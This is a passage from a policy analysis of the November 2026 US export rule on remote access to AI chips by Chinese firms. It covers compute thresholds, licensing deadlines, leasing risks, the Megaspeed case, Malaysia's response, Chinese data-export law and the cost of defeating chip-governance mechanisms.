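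Law firms differ on which companies the ownership test covers. The licence requirement refers to a company's headquarters and ultimate parent, but the note on customer checks also mentions control. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be taking a broad view of what makes a company a parent, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the requirement as covering firms that Chinese persons own or control. The test might or might not cover a Singaporean start-up with a large Chinese shareholder.

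### Twelve million TPP in chips

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is just under 758. A data centre that rents 758 H100s to restricted companies is therefore over the threshold, by a few hundred TPP. In practice this means 95 servers of eight chips, or 760 H100s. National Law Review made the same calculation for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
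|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The B300's rating is higher than the B200's because TPP uses whichever number format gives the highest result, and the B300 is especially fast with 4-bit numbers. The two chips are equally fast with 8-bit numbers, so by that measure a B300, like a B200, counts as about 2.3 H100e. For the threshold, a B300 counts as 3.4 H100s.

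Every sizeable Chinese tenancy described so far exceeds the limit. INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwell chips in Jakarta have a combined TPP of about 83 million, nearly seven times the threshold. The 36,000 B200s that ByteDance planned to rent from Aolani would have a TPP of 1.3 billion. By contrast, 758 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They would cost about $18 million a year at October's price for H100 transactions. A start-up could use a cluster that size to fine-tune models or run a modest service, but not to train a leading model.

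The limit applies to the data centre's restricted customers together. Ten Chinese start-ups with 80 H100s each would put their host over it, although none has a large cluster. But the limit does not combine what one company rents from unconnected hosts, which leaves some room for small rentals.

### Linked data centres and chips already installed

An operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing a cluster between buildings, because the calculation includes "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough to link them. Most cloud companies connect their sites in some way, so the definition could cover much of a provider's network. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It expects the aggregation method to be a main subject of comments to BIS.

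The rule also covers chips that have already arrived. If a data centre in Thailand buys 5,000 H100s for local customers and later rents 1,000 of them to Alibaba, BIS regards the new use as an in-country transfer, and whoever makes the change needs a licence. The operator is responsible even if it had no part in importing the chips. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn recipients about this, which makes it harder for an operator to claim it didn't know.

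BIS applies a law about goods to a service by treating a change of tenant as a transfer. The hardware doesn't move when Alibaba logs in, but its purpose changes. WilmerHale notes that this approach appears to extend BIS's authority to a service that companies outside the United States provide.

### The 90-day deadline

Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to restricted companies before publication must obtain a licence within 90 days of the 19 November effective date, by 17 February 2027, to continue. A data centre that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions", which could leave an operator that depends on Nvidia unable to get more chips.

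BIS doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, though it appears to mean the 12 million threshold, and WilmerHale cannot identify which prohibition the licence would lift. For example, a host that lawfully bought its chips in 2025 and has kept the same tenant has neither shipped anything nor changed the chips' use. BIS may have to rely mainly on the threat to future supplies. That threat would worry an operator still expanding more than one with a full building and a five-year lease.

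The deadline also applies to American operators. Oracle would need a licence to keep hosting a large ByteDance cluster in Johor, because the data-centre control has no exception for US-owned facilities abroad.

### The exemption for recommender systems

Computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system" does not count, provided the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Such a system must be exclusively for ranking, filtering or suggesting products, services or content to users. BIS's reason is that the systems that online shops and social networks use don't pose the same security threat as advanced AI models.

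ByteDance is an obvious beneficiary of the exemption, since TikTok depends on choosing which video to show next. But Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains that the exemption does not cover systems that incorporate generative models. ByteDance therefore cannot use it for a cluster that both ranks videos and trains a chatbot. The chips suit both jobs equally well, and the hardware does not verify the supplier's report of the arrangement, so the exemption depends on somebody checking what the tenant runs.

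### Licences for five countries

Separately, BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips going to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it considers the risk that chips will be diverted from these countries too high. The requirement applies regardless of the number of chips or the tenant's nationality, so a Malaysian operator that serves only local hospitals needs a licence for its next rack. When reviewing applications, BIS will consider national security, the quality of the country's own export controls, and how well its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement.

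The requirement does not apply if the final recipient or user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Suppliers using this exclusion must send BIS a monthly report listing the product, its TPP, the quantity, the parties and their ultimate parents. An American cloud company can therefore receive chips in Malaysia more easily than Aolani can, but it still needs a licence under section 744.24 to rent a large cluster to a Chinese company.

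The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS also threatens import restrictions and a lower status in the US control system for governments that tolerate evasion. For Malaysia, which has left such rentals to the data centres, that threat probably matters more than any single licence.

Holland & Knight also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved entities. BIS's summary names only the other five countries. Exports to the Emirates already needed licences under the 2023 controls, which the rule restored when it removed the Diffusion Rule's worldwide framework.

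The formal repeal also removes the controls on model weights. A licensed data centre in Malaysia may therefore let a Chinese tenant take a trained model back to China without a separate licence for the weights, unless the data centre's licence restricts this. Another part of the rule makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers, which restricts one way for Chinese companies to get chips of their own.

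### Data centres inside the United States

The rule does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents access to chips in Virginia. Those chips have not left the country, so no one has exported them, and an "in-country transfer" is defined as one within a foreign country. National Law Review notes that the preamble also refers to data centres "outside of the United States". ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify whether the rule covers such rentals.

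The omission of US data centers is strange, because the control is meant to limit Chinese training on American chips, but it has a clear legal reason. BIS could tie the control on foreign data centers to a shipment or a change in how exported hardware is used. Neither occurs at a data center in Virginia, so BIS would have to regulate the service alone. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS that power, and the Institute for Security and Technology describes the bill as covering foreign access to computing power in the United States.

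Section 744.24 applies fully in European cities such as Frankfurt and Oslo, so Europe has no such gap. A large cluster there needs a licence, as one in Johor does, although no separate requirement covers every chip sent to Germany or Norway.

### Whether rentals were already covered

BIS claims in the preamble that the October 2023 control "is not, and has never been" limited to chips that a Chinese company receives or owns. On this reading, a shipment was "for" a Chinese company if that company was the direct or indirect purchaser, or if it was the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it used more than half of the data centre's computing power. BIS says that suppliers that shipped without a licence in such cases "should submit a voluntary self disclosure".

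The 2023 primary-user test and the new threshold can produce different results. A Chinese company that uses 40,000 of a data centre's 100,000 H100s is not the primary user, but its share is more than 50 times the new threshold. A company that uses 60 of a small host's 100 H100s is the primary user, although its share is less than a tenth of the new threshold.

The reading matters most for clusters that an operator bought for one tenant. Indosat reportedly ordered its Jakarta racks only after INF Tech had signed, so its purchase closely resembles what BIS describes. General-purpose clouds face much less risk because they rarely have a Chinese customer that uses half a site.

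National Law Review calls the claim retroactive and compares it to a conjuring trick. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's statements about past deployments as "significant but contestable". Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the earlier rules "arguably" did not prevent remote access. The law firms advise companies that may now face investigation, so they have reason to emphasise doubt. But their best evidence comes from BIS itself, which had published the opposite advice and supported a bill to give it power over remote access.

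BIS does have an answer, because its advisory opinions concerned the service of providing computing power, while the 2023 control concerned the shipment of chips. Selling computing time could have been legal even if shipping the chips for that purpose was not. In ordinary English, a server bought to meet a Chinese company's order can reasonably be described as "for" that company.

That argument is more convincing for the Jakarta deal than for the 50 per cent test, which companies could not have found in the 2023 rule. BIS also calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which would have been much less necessary if the largest rentals had already needed licences. On this evidence, the 2023 wording could support a case against a supplier that knew it was filling a Chinese tenant's order, but it only weakly supports treating every majority-Chinese data centre as a past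 violation.

If passed, the Remote Access Security Act would strengthen BIS's future authority but would not settle what the law required in 2024. China's Ministry of Commerce objects more broadly, and has called the rule an abuse of export controls, according to Hindustan Times.

### How long the rule might delay Chinese developers

ChinaTalk estimates that restricting remote access adds about six months to the US lead in AI. By its count, China has 3.6 million H100e of frontier-usable compute, and losing all rented compute would leave it with 2.4 million. That remainder would have to grow by half to return to the earlier level.

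How long that takes depends on the growth rate:

delay in years = ln(3.6 ÷ (3.6 − *L*)) ÷ ln(*g*)

*L* is the rented compute lost, in millions of H100e, and *g* is the factor by which the remaining compute grows each year. A six-month recovery requires a *g* of 2.25, or growth of 125 per cent a year. The Institute for Progress's October forecast implies slower growth, with China's non-rented compute rising from 3.6 to 6.0 million H100e by the end of 2027, or by about 67 per cent in roughly a year.

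| Rented compute lost | Delay at 125% annual growth | Delay at 67% annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.2 million H100e | 6 months | 9.5 months |
| Half | 2.7 months | 4.3 months |
| A quarter | 1.3 months | 2 months |

This simple check on ChinaTalk's estimate of a six-month delay shows how quickly the delay shrinks if Chinese companies keep part of the pool, though it does not reconstruct ChinaTalk's model. Companies might keep some access because BIS could license most existing tenants under a case-by-case policy, or because they may move some work outside the rule's scope, to the United States or to hosts below the threshold. Some operators may also continue without a licence or conceal who the tenant is. Blacklisting individual companies, as Washington has done with Megaspeed, can deter some of them.

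The calculation also leaves out the additional 1.8 million H100e that the Institute had expected Chinese companies to rent by the end of 2027. If they lose both the existing pool and that growth, China's total at that date would be 6.0 million H100e instead of 8.8 million, nearly a third less.

Companies' expectations suggest a similar or longer delay. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas access, according to a person with knowledge of its operations cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The person estimated that Moonshot's next flagship model, Kimi K4, could slip to around mid-2027. Moonshot prefers overseas providers, so it is more exposed than most companies.

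Z.AI, another Beijing developer, might not release its GLM-5.5 model until the first quarter of 2027 or later, partly because of the rule. The model was already behind schedule because American companies have become better at stopping distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one.

The largest companies have more protection. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stockpiles of Nvidia chips and get priority for the best Chinese ones, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Even so, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow. A consultant quoted in the same article thinks middlemen may be able to lease capacity in Japan or Kazakhstan. Neither country is among the five newly named, but the data-centre control applies in both.

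Most of these forecasts assume that Commerce will enforce the rule. Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis expects the rule to "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access". ChinaTalk is less certain, because a week after the rule appeared President Trump pressed Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang, who had stepped down during a scandal over diverted chips and espionage. Critics also accuse Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of stalling an earlier crackdown on diversion. On 2 December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compared firm enforcement with trading controls for concessions from Beijing, and judged something between the two more likely. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's summary of 3 December still describes the rule as BIS first issued it, so data centres preparing applications for the February deadline have only the original text to work from.

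## What renters reveal and what they can lose

The price of a lease doesn't reflect several risks that a company avoids by running its own chips at home. The host learns something about the tenant and its work, and the tenant can lose access before finishing it. Both can also face action from the United States, the host country or China, even over an arrangement that looked lawful when they signed it.

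### What a host can see

A host knows who signed the contract and which bank account pays. Neither has to be in the final user's name, since an intermediary or a local subsidiary may sign. But more companies in the chain now ask who the final user is. Nvidia's staff visit data centres, check contracts and interview end users, according to a Reuters report relayed in Infobae's *Nvidia exigió que más de la mitad de sus ventas de nube* (2026). Under the November 2026 rule, suppliers also need a data centre's checks on who owns its customers. What a tenant tells its host may therefore reach Nvidia and, on request, BIS.

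Electricity use reveals the scale and type of work, even to a building owner with no access to the servers. A cluster of 2,400 H100s draws about 3.4 megawatts when busy. Training keeps it near that level day and night for weeks, with brief dips when the chips wait for one another or save a copy of the model. When the cluster serves users instead, its power use rises and falls each day, and the hour of the peak suggests the users' time zone.

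A cloud operator sees more because it runs the network and can record which addresses the tenant connects to, how much data passes and when. An 80-terabyte upload followed by two months of little traffic looks like training, while thousands of short connections a second look like a service open to the public. The operator's monitoring also shows how many chips exchange data with one another, which indicates roughly how large a job is.

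How much of a renter's data and model weights the host can access depends on the type of lease. In an ordinary cloud, the operator controls the software that divides each machine among customers and could use it to read their memory. A tenant that rents whole servers and installs its own operating system removes that layer, but the host's technicians can still reach the hardware. A company that only houses other people's servers sees the least. YTL Power, which owns data centres in Johor, says it provides space, power, cooling and connectivity (The Business Times, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). It would therefore know about its tenants' electricity use and perhaps their network traffic, but little about the computing itself.

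### What encryption hides

With ordinary encryption, an engineer in Beijing can protect files on their way to a data center in Johor and on the disks there. But the chips have to compute on decrypted data, so the training data and model weights are exposed in memory while the job runs.

With confidential computing, the server's main processor and the AI chip keep the tenant's data in protected memory that the operator's software cannot read, and they encrypt the data that passes between them. They also sign a description of their own state, which the tenant can check before sending any data. Nvidia introduced the feature on the H100 and extended it in Blackwell to the fast links between chips. It is not publicly known whether Chinese tenants use it. Even if they do, the operator still sees the contract, the power draw, the volume of traffic and the length of the job.

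Confidential computing and chip governance mechanisms both depend on hardware that can withstand attack by whoever physically holds it. A government relies on that protection against a chip's owner, and a tenant relies on it against the host. A tenant that believes a skilled owner could break a governed chip therefore has reason to doubt that confidential computing will keep its secrets from a skilled host.

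### Consumer companies and military users

A consumer-internet company has little to hide from a host. Newspapers have already reported ByteDance's presence in Malaysia, and few people would be surprised that it trains chatbots there. Alibaba and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their models, so a host that copied those weights before release would gain only a short lead. Unreleased methods and customers' data are more sensitive, but a company can estimate how much money it would lose if they were taken.

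A military or intelligence user may need to keep the existence of the job itself secret. The training data could show what a radar or satellite can detect, and the size and timing of a run, which encryption doesn't hide, could indicate how far a programme has progressed. The host may also be subject to a government that cooperates with Washington. Exposure could do more lasting harm to an intelligence service than to an internet company, which may lose its lease, because the service cannot take back what a rival has learned.

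A little evidence suggests that such users prefer to hold the chips themselves. A Chinese university with close ties to the People's Liberation Army bought H200s in October despite being on a US blacklist, according to procurement records cited by Reuters in The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. A single purchase does not establish the motive. The university may have wanted secrecy or found no host willing to accept it.

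### How a lease can end early

The clearest case of a provider withdrawing is Oracle's reported cancellation of its lease to Tencent. The Financial Times disclosed the deal on 30 September 2026. The lease covered about 100,000 advanced chips in several Oracle data centres in South-East Asia for five years, at an estimated $7 billion. Tencent was to pay about 30 per cent in advance, according to Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026).

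On 4 November the Financial Times reported that Oracle had cancelled its AI deal with Tencent after US officials raised concerns. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Oracle, Tencent and the White House did not respond to its questions, according to Business Standard's *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026). If the report is right, officials' concerns were enough to end the contract nearly two weeks before BIS announced its rule.

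None of the accounts describes Tencent as already training on these chips, so it seems to have lost future capacity rather than work in progress. The US government did not stop every such lease. ByteDance and Alibaba still had large contracts with American providers at the time, according to Infobae.

Chip suppliers can also pressure hosts. On 3 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese customers. The newspaper's five sources said Nvidia's sales and regional teams gave the instruction orally. The instruction applies worldwide but only to new contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report when AFP asked, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*.

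A limit on new contracts threatens a tenant's renewal or expansion more than it threatens a run already under way. Many hosts would still struggle to meet such a limit. Datasection gets about nine-tenths of its revenue from NauNau Japan, whose end customer is reportedly Tencent. If all that revenue counts as Chinese business, Datasection's other sales would have to grow about tenfold to cut the Chinese share to 49 per cent. A provider in Singapore told the Financial Times that it was very difficult to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States.

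Some hosts have already lost their supply of new chips. In July Nvidia reportedly cut the number of customers approved to buy its AI chips in Asia by more than half, after stricter reviews in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Hosts that failed the reviews could correct the problems and apply again. Their tenants could keep using the chips already installed, but could not count on getting more from those hosts.

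BIS could also refuse a licence. Existing hosts of large Chinese tenants have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one, so refusals or unanswered applications could end many leases at about the same time.

In the week before the rule appeared, three people told Reuters that Chinese companies were trying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared new restrictions. A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed this internally, other companies had contacted data-centre operators, and smaller laboratories were considering it. At the same time, traders were stockpiling restricted chips for China's grey market.

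Reserving early protects a tenant from shortages but can increase its loss if the lease ends early. An upfront payment of 30 per cent on a five-year contract covers 18 months of rent. A tenant that lost access after six months would have paid for a year of computing it never received, unless the host refunded it.

Hosts have financial reasons to keep their tenants. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, told Parliament in October that data centres would have to pay for contracted electricity even if they did not use it, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). An operator that evicted its main customer would still owe that bill. Most operators would probably evict such a customer only if they expected to lose more by keeping it, for example their supply of Nvidia chips.

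### Pricing an interruption

A tenant can express this risk as an expected cost and add it to the rent:

expected interruption cost = *p* × (*W* + *R* + *U*)

*p* is the probability that the lease ends before the job does. *W* is the cost of repeating lost work, *R* is the extra cost of finishing the job elsewhere, and *U* is any prepaid rent that the host keeps.

Suppose the host cuts the tenant off 30 days into the 60-day job on 2,400 H100s at $2.74 per chip-hour. The tenant has prepaid nothing, finds another host at October's median advertised price of $3.53, and spends $50,000 moving its data again. Its loss then depends mainly on whether it kept a recent copy of the model somewhere else.

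| Cost | Daily copy kept elsewhere | No copy outside the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating lost work (*W*) | $203,000 | $6,100,000 |
| Higher rent for the remaining 30 days (*R*) | $1,365,000 | $1,365,000 |
| Moving the data again (*R*) | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total loss | $1,618,000 | $7,515,000 |
| Expected cost if *p* is 10% | $162,000 | $751,000 |
| Expected cost per planned chip-hour | $0.05 | $0.22 |

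These amounts are small compared with the rent, but they can matter when renting and owning cost nearly the same. For an H100 bought at the Chinese price and kept for three years, the rental premium *s* was minus $0.12 an hour. With daily copies, the expected cost of interruption raises *s* to about minus $0.07. Without daily copies, *s* rises to about plus $0.10, and owning becomes slightly cheaper.

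Large models are harder to copy every day. To resume training exactly where it stopped, a developer needs the weights and the running averages that guide each update, together about seven times the size of the weights alone. For a trillion-parameter model, this is around 14 terabytes, which would take 13 days to send at 100 megabits per second or 31 hours at a gigabit per second. The Chinese developer in Malaysia produced only a few hundred gigabytes of results, so it could have sent a copy home every day even on a slow connection.

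The hardest term to estimate is *p*, because there is no public record of how often such leases end early. It also rises with the length of the lease. If the chance of losing access is the same every month, it adds up as follows:

| Chance of losing access in any month | Over two months | Over three years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 30% | 45% |
| 5% | 10% | 84% | 95% |

A monthly risk that a developer could accept for one training run may be too high for a company planning to serve customers from the same cluster for years. The risk also varies from month to month, and the February deadline makes early 2027 more dangerous than the months before it.

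Replacing rented chips can cost much more than the lost work. Infobae cites a Tom's Hardware calculation that Tencent's Oracle lease came to about $1.60 per chip-hour. In October, a Chinese provider asked $2.18 per chip-hour for a five-year H100 lease. If Tencent's chips were H100s, replacing all 100,000 at that price would cost an extra $2.5 billion over five years, or about $5 billion at the $2.74 index price. Neither company has disclosed which chips the deal covered, and Tencent might not find that many at any of these prices.

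Replacing lost access costs a tenant most when it needs Blackwell chips and, because no host will accept it, has to buy them on China's grey market. At the prices used earlier, a B300 costs $8.66 per useful hour to rent and $19.81 to own in China. Suppose a company plans three years of work and is certain to lose its lease halfway through. It would pay an average of about $14.24 an hour, still well below the cost of owning from the start, provided it keeps the replacement chips long enough to spread their cost over a normal working life. Lost work and prepaid rent would narrow the gap, but the risk of cancellation alone is a poor reason to buy smuggled Blackwells in advance.

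### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that spun off from a Chinese gaming business in 2023. Bloomberg calculated that it and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. That made it the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia.

The allegations against Megaspeed concern two different activities. US authorities are investigating whether it diverted chips to China, which would break export controls. Journalists have reported that Alibaba remotely used Megaspeed chips located in Malaysia, which most lawyers thought was permitted at the time. Evidence that Alibaba used chips in Johor would not show that any chips went to China, and might even suggest that they stayed there in Johor.

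The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises the official account, which comes from a joint statement that the US Commerce and Justice departments issued on 16 November 2026. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

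The statement announces no charges but includes a promise to pursue Megaspeed "for any criminal conduct that may have occurred", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*.

Company filings provide firmer evidence about ownership and money. They show that Swiftdata, a Singaporean firm, owns Megaspeed, which owns Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, provided financing through Speedmatrix, which pledged its IT equipment and intellectual property to Apex as collateral, according to The Business Times. Megaspeed listed another Malaysian affiliate, MSFusion, as a wholly owned subsidiary in 2024, but by 2026 MSFusion's only shareholder was WFCT Cayman Holdings.

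The loan connects Alibaba to the company that held the equipment. This is consistent with reports that Alibaba used the chips, but does not establish that it did. A restricted company that finances its host also risks losing its money as well as its access to computing. If Speedmatrix could not repay, Apex, as an Alibaba subsidiary, might need a licence under US rules to take the equipment that forms part of its security.

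The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in one of YTL's Johor data centres. Malaysia's trade ministry says Speedmatrix was a tenant that brought its own servers and AI chips, according to Lowyat.NET's *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*. YTL called reports that its data centres had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue".

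On 23 November, BIS added Megaspeed and six related firms, including Apex, to its Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence to receive US-regulated goods. BIS said the firms posed a significant risk of diverting advanced computing products to unauthorised users. The listing took effect immediately, with 30 days for shipments already in transit, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

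Megaspeed denies illegally diverting chips and says its business is lawful. On 12 November it said it had hired a US law firm to review its compliance and inventory its chips. Alibaba called the listing of Apex a mistake and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. A listing is an administrative measure and does not prove that anyone committed a crime.

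Specialists disagree about how much the listing adds. Chris McGuire, a former US export-control official, points out that BIS left out a designation that extends such restrictions to more foreign-made products, and Nvidia's chips are made mostly in Taiwan. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, a separate US rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. BIS will also now refuse licences for Megaspeed by default. Tom's Hardware has the better argument on the newest chips, but both points concern future purchases. A tenant already using Megaspeed's machines faces more immediate threats from a shortage of spare parts and the loss of the building.

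### Malaysia's response

The threat to the building came from the Malaysian government. On 13 November its trade ministry said it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and was checking with customs whether they had re-exported chips, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). On 24 November the ministry announced that the country's investment agency would advise every data-centre operator not to host, lease space to or serve the seven listed firms. The Straits Times' *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* quotes the ministry as saying Malaysia "will not allow itself to be used" to get around export controls.

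The US listing restricts supplies to Megaspeed but does not switch off chips that are already running. Malaysia's advice could leave those chips without a data centre to house them, if operators follow it. The advice is not binding, and Johari has said that the US restrictions on the seven firms may be temporary. But an operator that needs a US licence for its next delivery would take a risk by ignoring the advice.

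In June 2025 the Malaysian ministry said data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions, but on 18 November 2026 Johari told operators they "must comply with US rules and regulations" to do business in the country. He was still asking Washington whether the new licensing requirements covered services to third parties.

Malaysia has a large stake in offshore cloud access. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. Sources in industry and government told The Straits Times that ByteDance leases about 90 per cent of the computing capacity in Johor. A person familiar with DayOne gave a less alarming account, saying that TikTok had under 40 per cent of DayOne's bookings and used the space for ordinary processors, not AI chips. The two figures measure different things, and neither comes from a published record.

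A banker in Kuala Lumpur who finances data centres said his institution had put new deals on hold and expected to wait three to six months for clarity. A former manager of a Malaysian project thought up to half of the signed future capacity in South-East Asia might never be built. A Johor state official expected some delays but no widespread cancellations. A tenant can therefore lose planned capacity because a bank withdraws, even if neither the host nor BIS has refused anything.

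### Years of renting with few penalties

Until November 2026, the risk looked much smaller. Chinese companies had rented advanced chips abroad for years, and some hosts talked about it publicly. As late as August, The Next Web described the practice as legal. By then the Commerce Department had shelved draft rules, including one to limit sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

Prosecutors focused on smuggling. The joint statement on Megaspeed cites six investigations into alleged semiconductor smuggling, with 17 defendants in total. Prosecutors allege that the co-founder of Super Micro, a server maker, and two others conspired to divert servers to China through a South-East Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion of them. None of the three has been convicted.

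Blacklisting was slow too. BIS had added no companies to the Entity List since October 2025, according to Fakti.bg. BIS listed Megaspeed about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to the company and at least 22 months after Commerce began investigating it. A tenant that assumed a 5 per cent monthly chance of losing access in 2024 would probably have greatly overestimated the risk.

This record is a weaker guide to 2027 because it comes from a period when most lawyers thought renting was lawful and hosts had no licence to lose. It still suggests that new rules may take a long time to affect an individual tenant, and that informal pressure, as in Oracle's case, can work much faster than prosecution.

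### China's limits on sending data abroad

Tenants also face pressure at home. Senior officials from Guangdong province, where Tencent is based, visited the company and asked it to support Chinese-made chips, according to the Financial Times report that described Oracle's cancellation. A Chinese company that signs a large overseas lease may therefore lose some political goodwill, even if the US government permits the lease.

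Chinese law limits the data a tenant may send to its rented cluster. Under provisions that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in March 2024, a company generally needs a government security assessment to export personal information on more than a million people in a year. For sensitive information, such as medical or financial records, the threshold is 10,000 people. Smaller exports of personal information may require a standard contract or a certificate. "Important data", which could harm national security or the economy if it leaked, needs an assessment in any quantity.

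These rules don't completely ban exporting users' data, but a popular chatbot has far more than a million users, so training on their conversations in Johor would normally require official approval. Public web pages and computer code rarely raise this problem. The provisions also exempt personal information that a company collected abroad and only processed in China, as long as the company adds no Chinese personal information or important data.

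The limits apply however the data travels, so carrying hard drives abroad in a suitcase counts as an export, as uploading does. It is unclear from the published account of the 80-terabyte flight to Malaysia whether any of that data needed approval. For serious violations of the personal-information law, regulators can fine a company up to 5 per cent of its previous year's turnover, which for a large internet company could be more than the cost of the lease.

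A separate law forbids sending state secrets abroad without approval, so a military laboratory would have to keep its classified data in China even if it trusted its host.

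## What breaking a governed chip would take

A company that runs AI chips on its own premises has no cloud provider to monitor it or cut off its access. If the chips are governed, though, the company has to accept the governance mechanism or defeat it. Some mechanisms would hinder only companies that run their own chips, while others would restrict anyone who uses the chips, including a cloud customer renting them in Johor.

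The cost-to-break has two parts. *F* is the one-time cost of developing a break, and *v* is the further cost for each chip. Grey-market prices in China give some evidence about *v*, but no public estimate of *F* exists for any AI chip.

### Location checks and licences

A location check depends on the chip proving its identity, usually with a secret key stored inside it, and on an accurate measurement of how long its reply takes. An owner in Shenzhen who wanted a chip to appear to be in Malaysia would have to defeat either the identity proof or the timing measurement. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, estimate the defender's costs at under $1 million for firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of reference servers. They rate the method as highly effective but accept that a determined evader could distort the timing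 or compromise a server. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that slowing the reply tends to look suspicious, because a slow enough reply could come from almost anywhere on Earth.

An owner with physical access to the chip may also be able to extract its key. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, therefore propose identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences. They tested 24 H200s and identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time from one run, and every time from two. But each run took about 2.9 seconds. If that varied by 1 per cent, the uncertainty would be 29 milliseconds, in which light could travel 4,350 kilometres and back. The test is good evidence that the method can tell chips apart, but much weaker evidence that it can locate them.

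The owner of a smuggled chip may not need to break a check that only reports location, because the chip can stay disconnected from the checking service. The manufacturer may notice that the chip isn't reporting and investigate whoever bought it, which makes smuggling riskier and probably more expensive. That raises *v* but not *F*, unless the chip also needs a licence that lapses when the check fails.

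A rented chip in Johor passes the location check without tampering because it is where it is supposed to be. The tenant may even be able to help prove this. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a method for locating rented chips without the manufacturer's keys. The method placed a B200 within 79 kilometres and an older V100 within 298 kilometres, and either radius is small enough to tell Johor from mainland China.

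Renewable licences are harder to ignore, because a chip without one stops or slows down. Ansari reports that under a scheme the research organisation RAND described in 2024, a chip with an expired licence would fall to 1 per cent of its normal performance. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes licensing through firmware, which existing chips with certain fairly common security features might support within a year.

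A firmware licence relies on a few components to decide for the whole chip, so one flaw could defeat it. The many-block design mentioned earlier, from Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), avoids that weakness. Each block starts with no allowance when the power comes on, gains some from each valid licence and uses it up as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops a small but essential part of the chip's operation. In the main design, the blocks hold no secret worth stealing because they need only the issuer's public key to check a licence.

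The host obtains the licence for a rented chip. The tenant notices the licence only if the issuer refuses to renew it or sets conditions on who may use the chip. For example, an issuer could require the host to pass the ownership checks expected under the November 2026 rule. The tenant could not solve that problem by tampering, because the chip is in someone else's building.

### Cluster limits and workload reports

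A cluster limit lets chips exchange data at full speed only within an authorised group. To build a larger cluster, the owner would have to make the chips accept full-speed connections from chips that their keys don't authenticate. One proposal, which came out of a BIS request for comment, would keep connections outside the group below one gigabyte a second.

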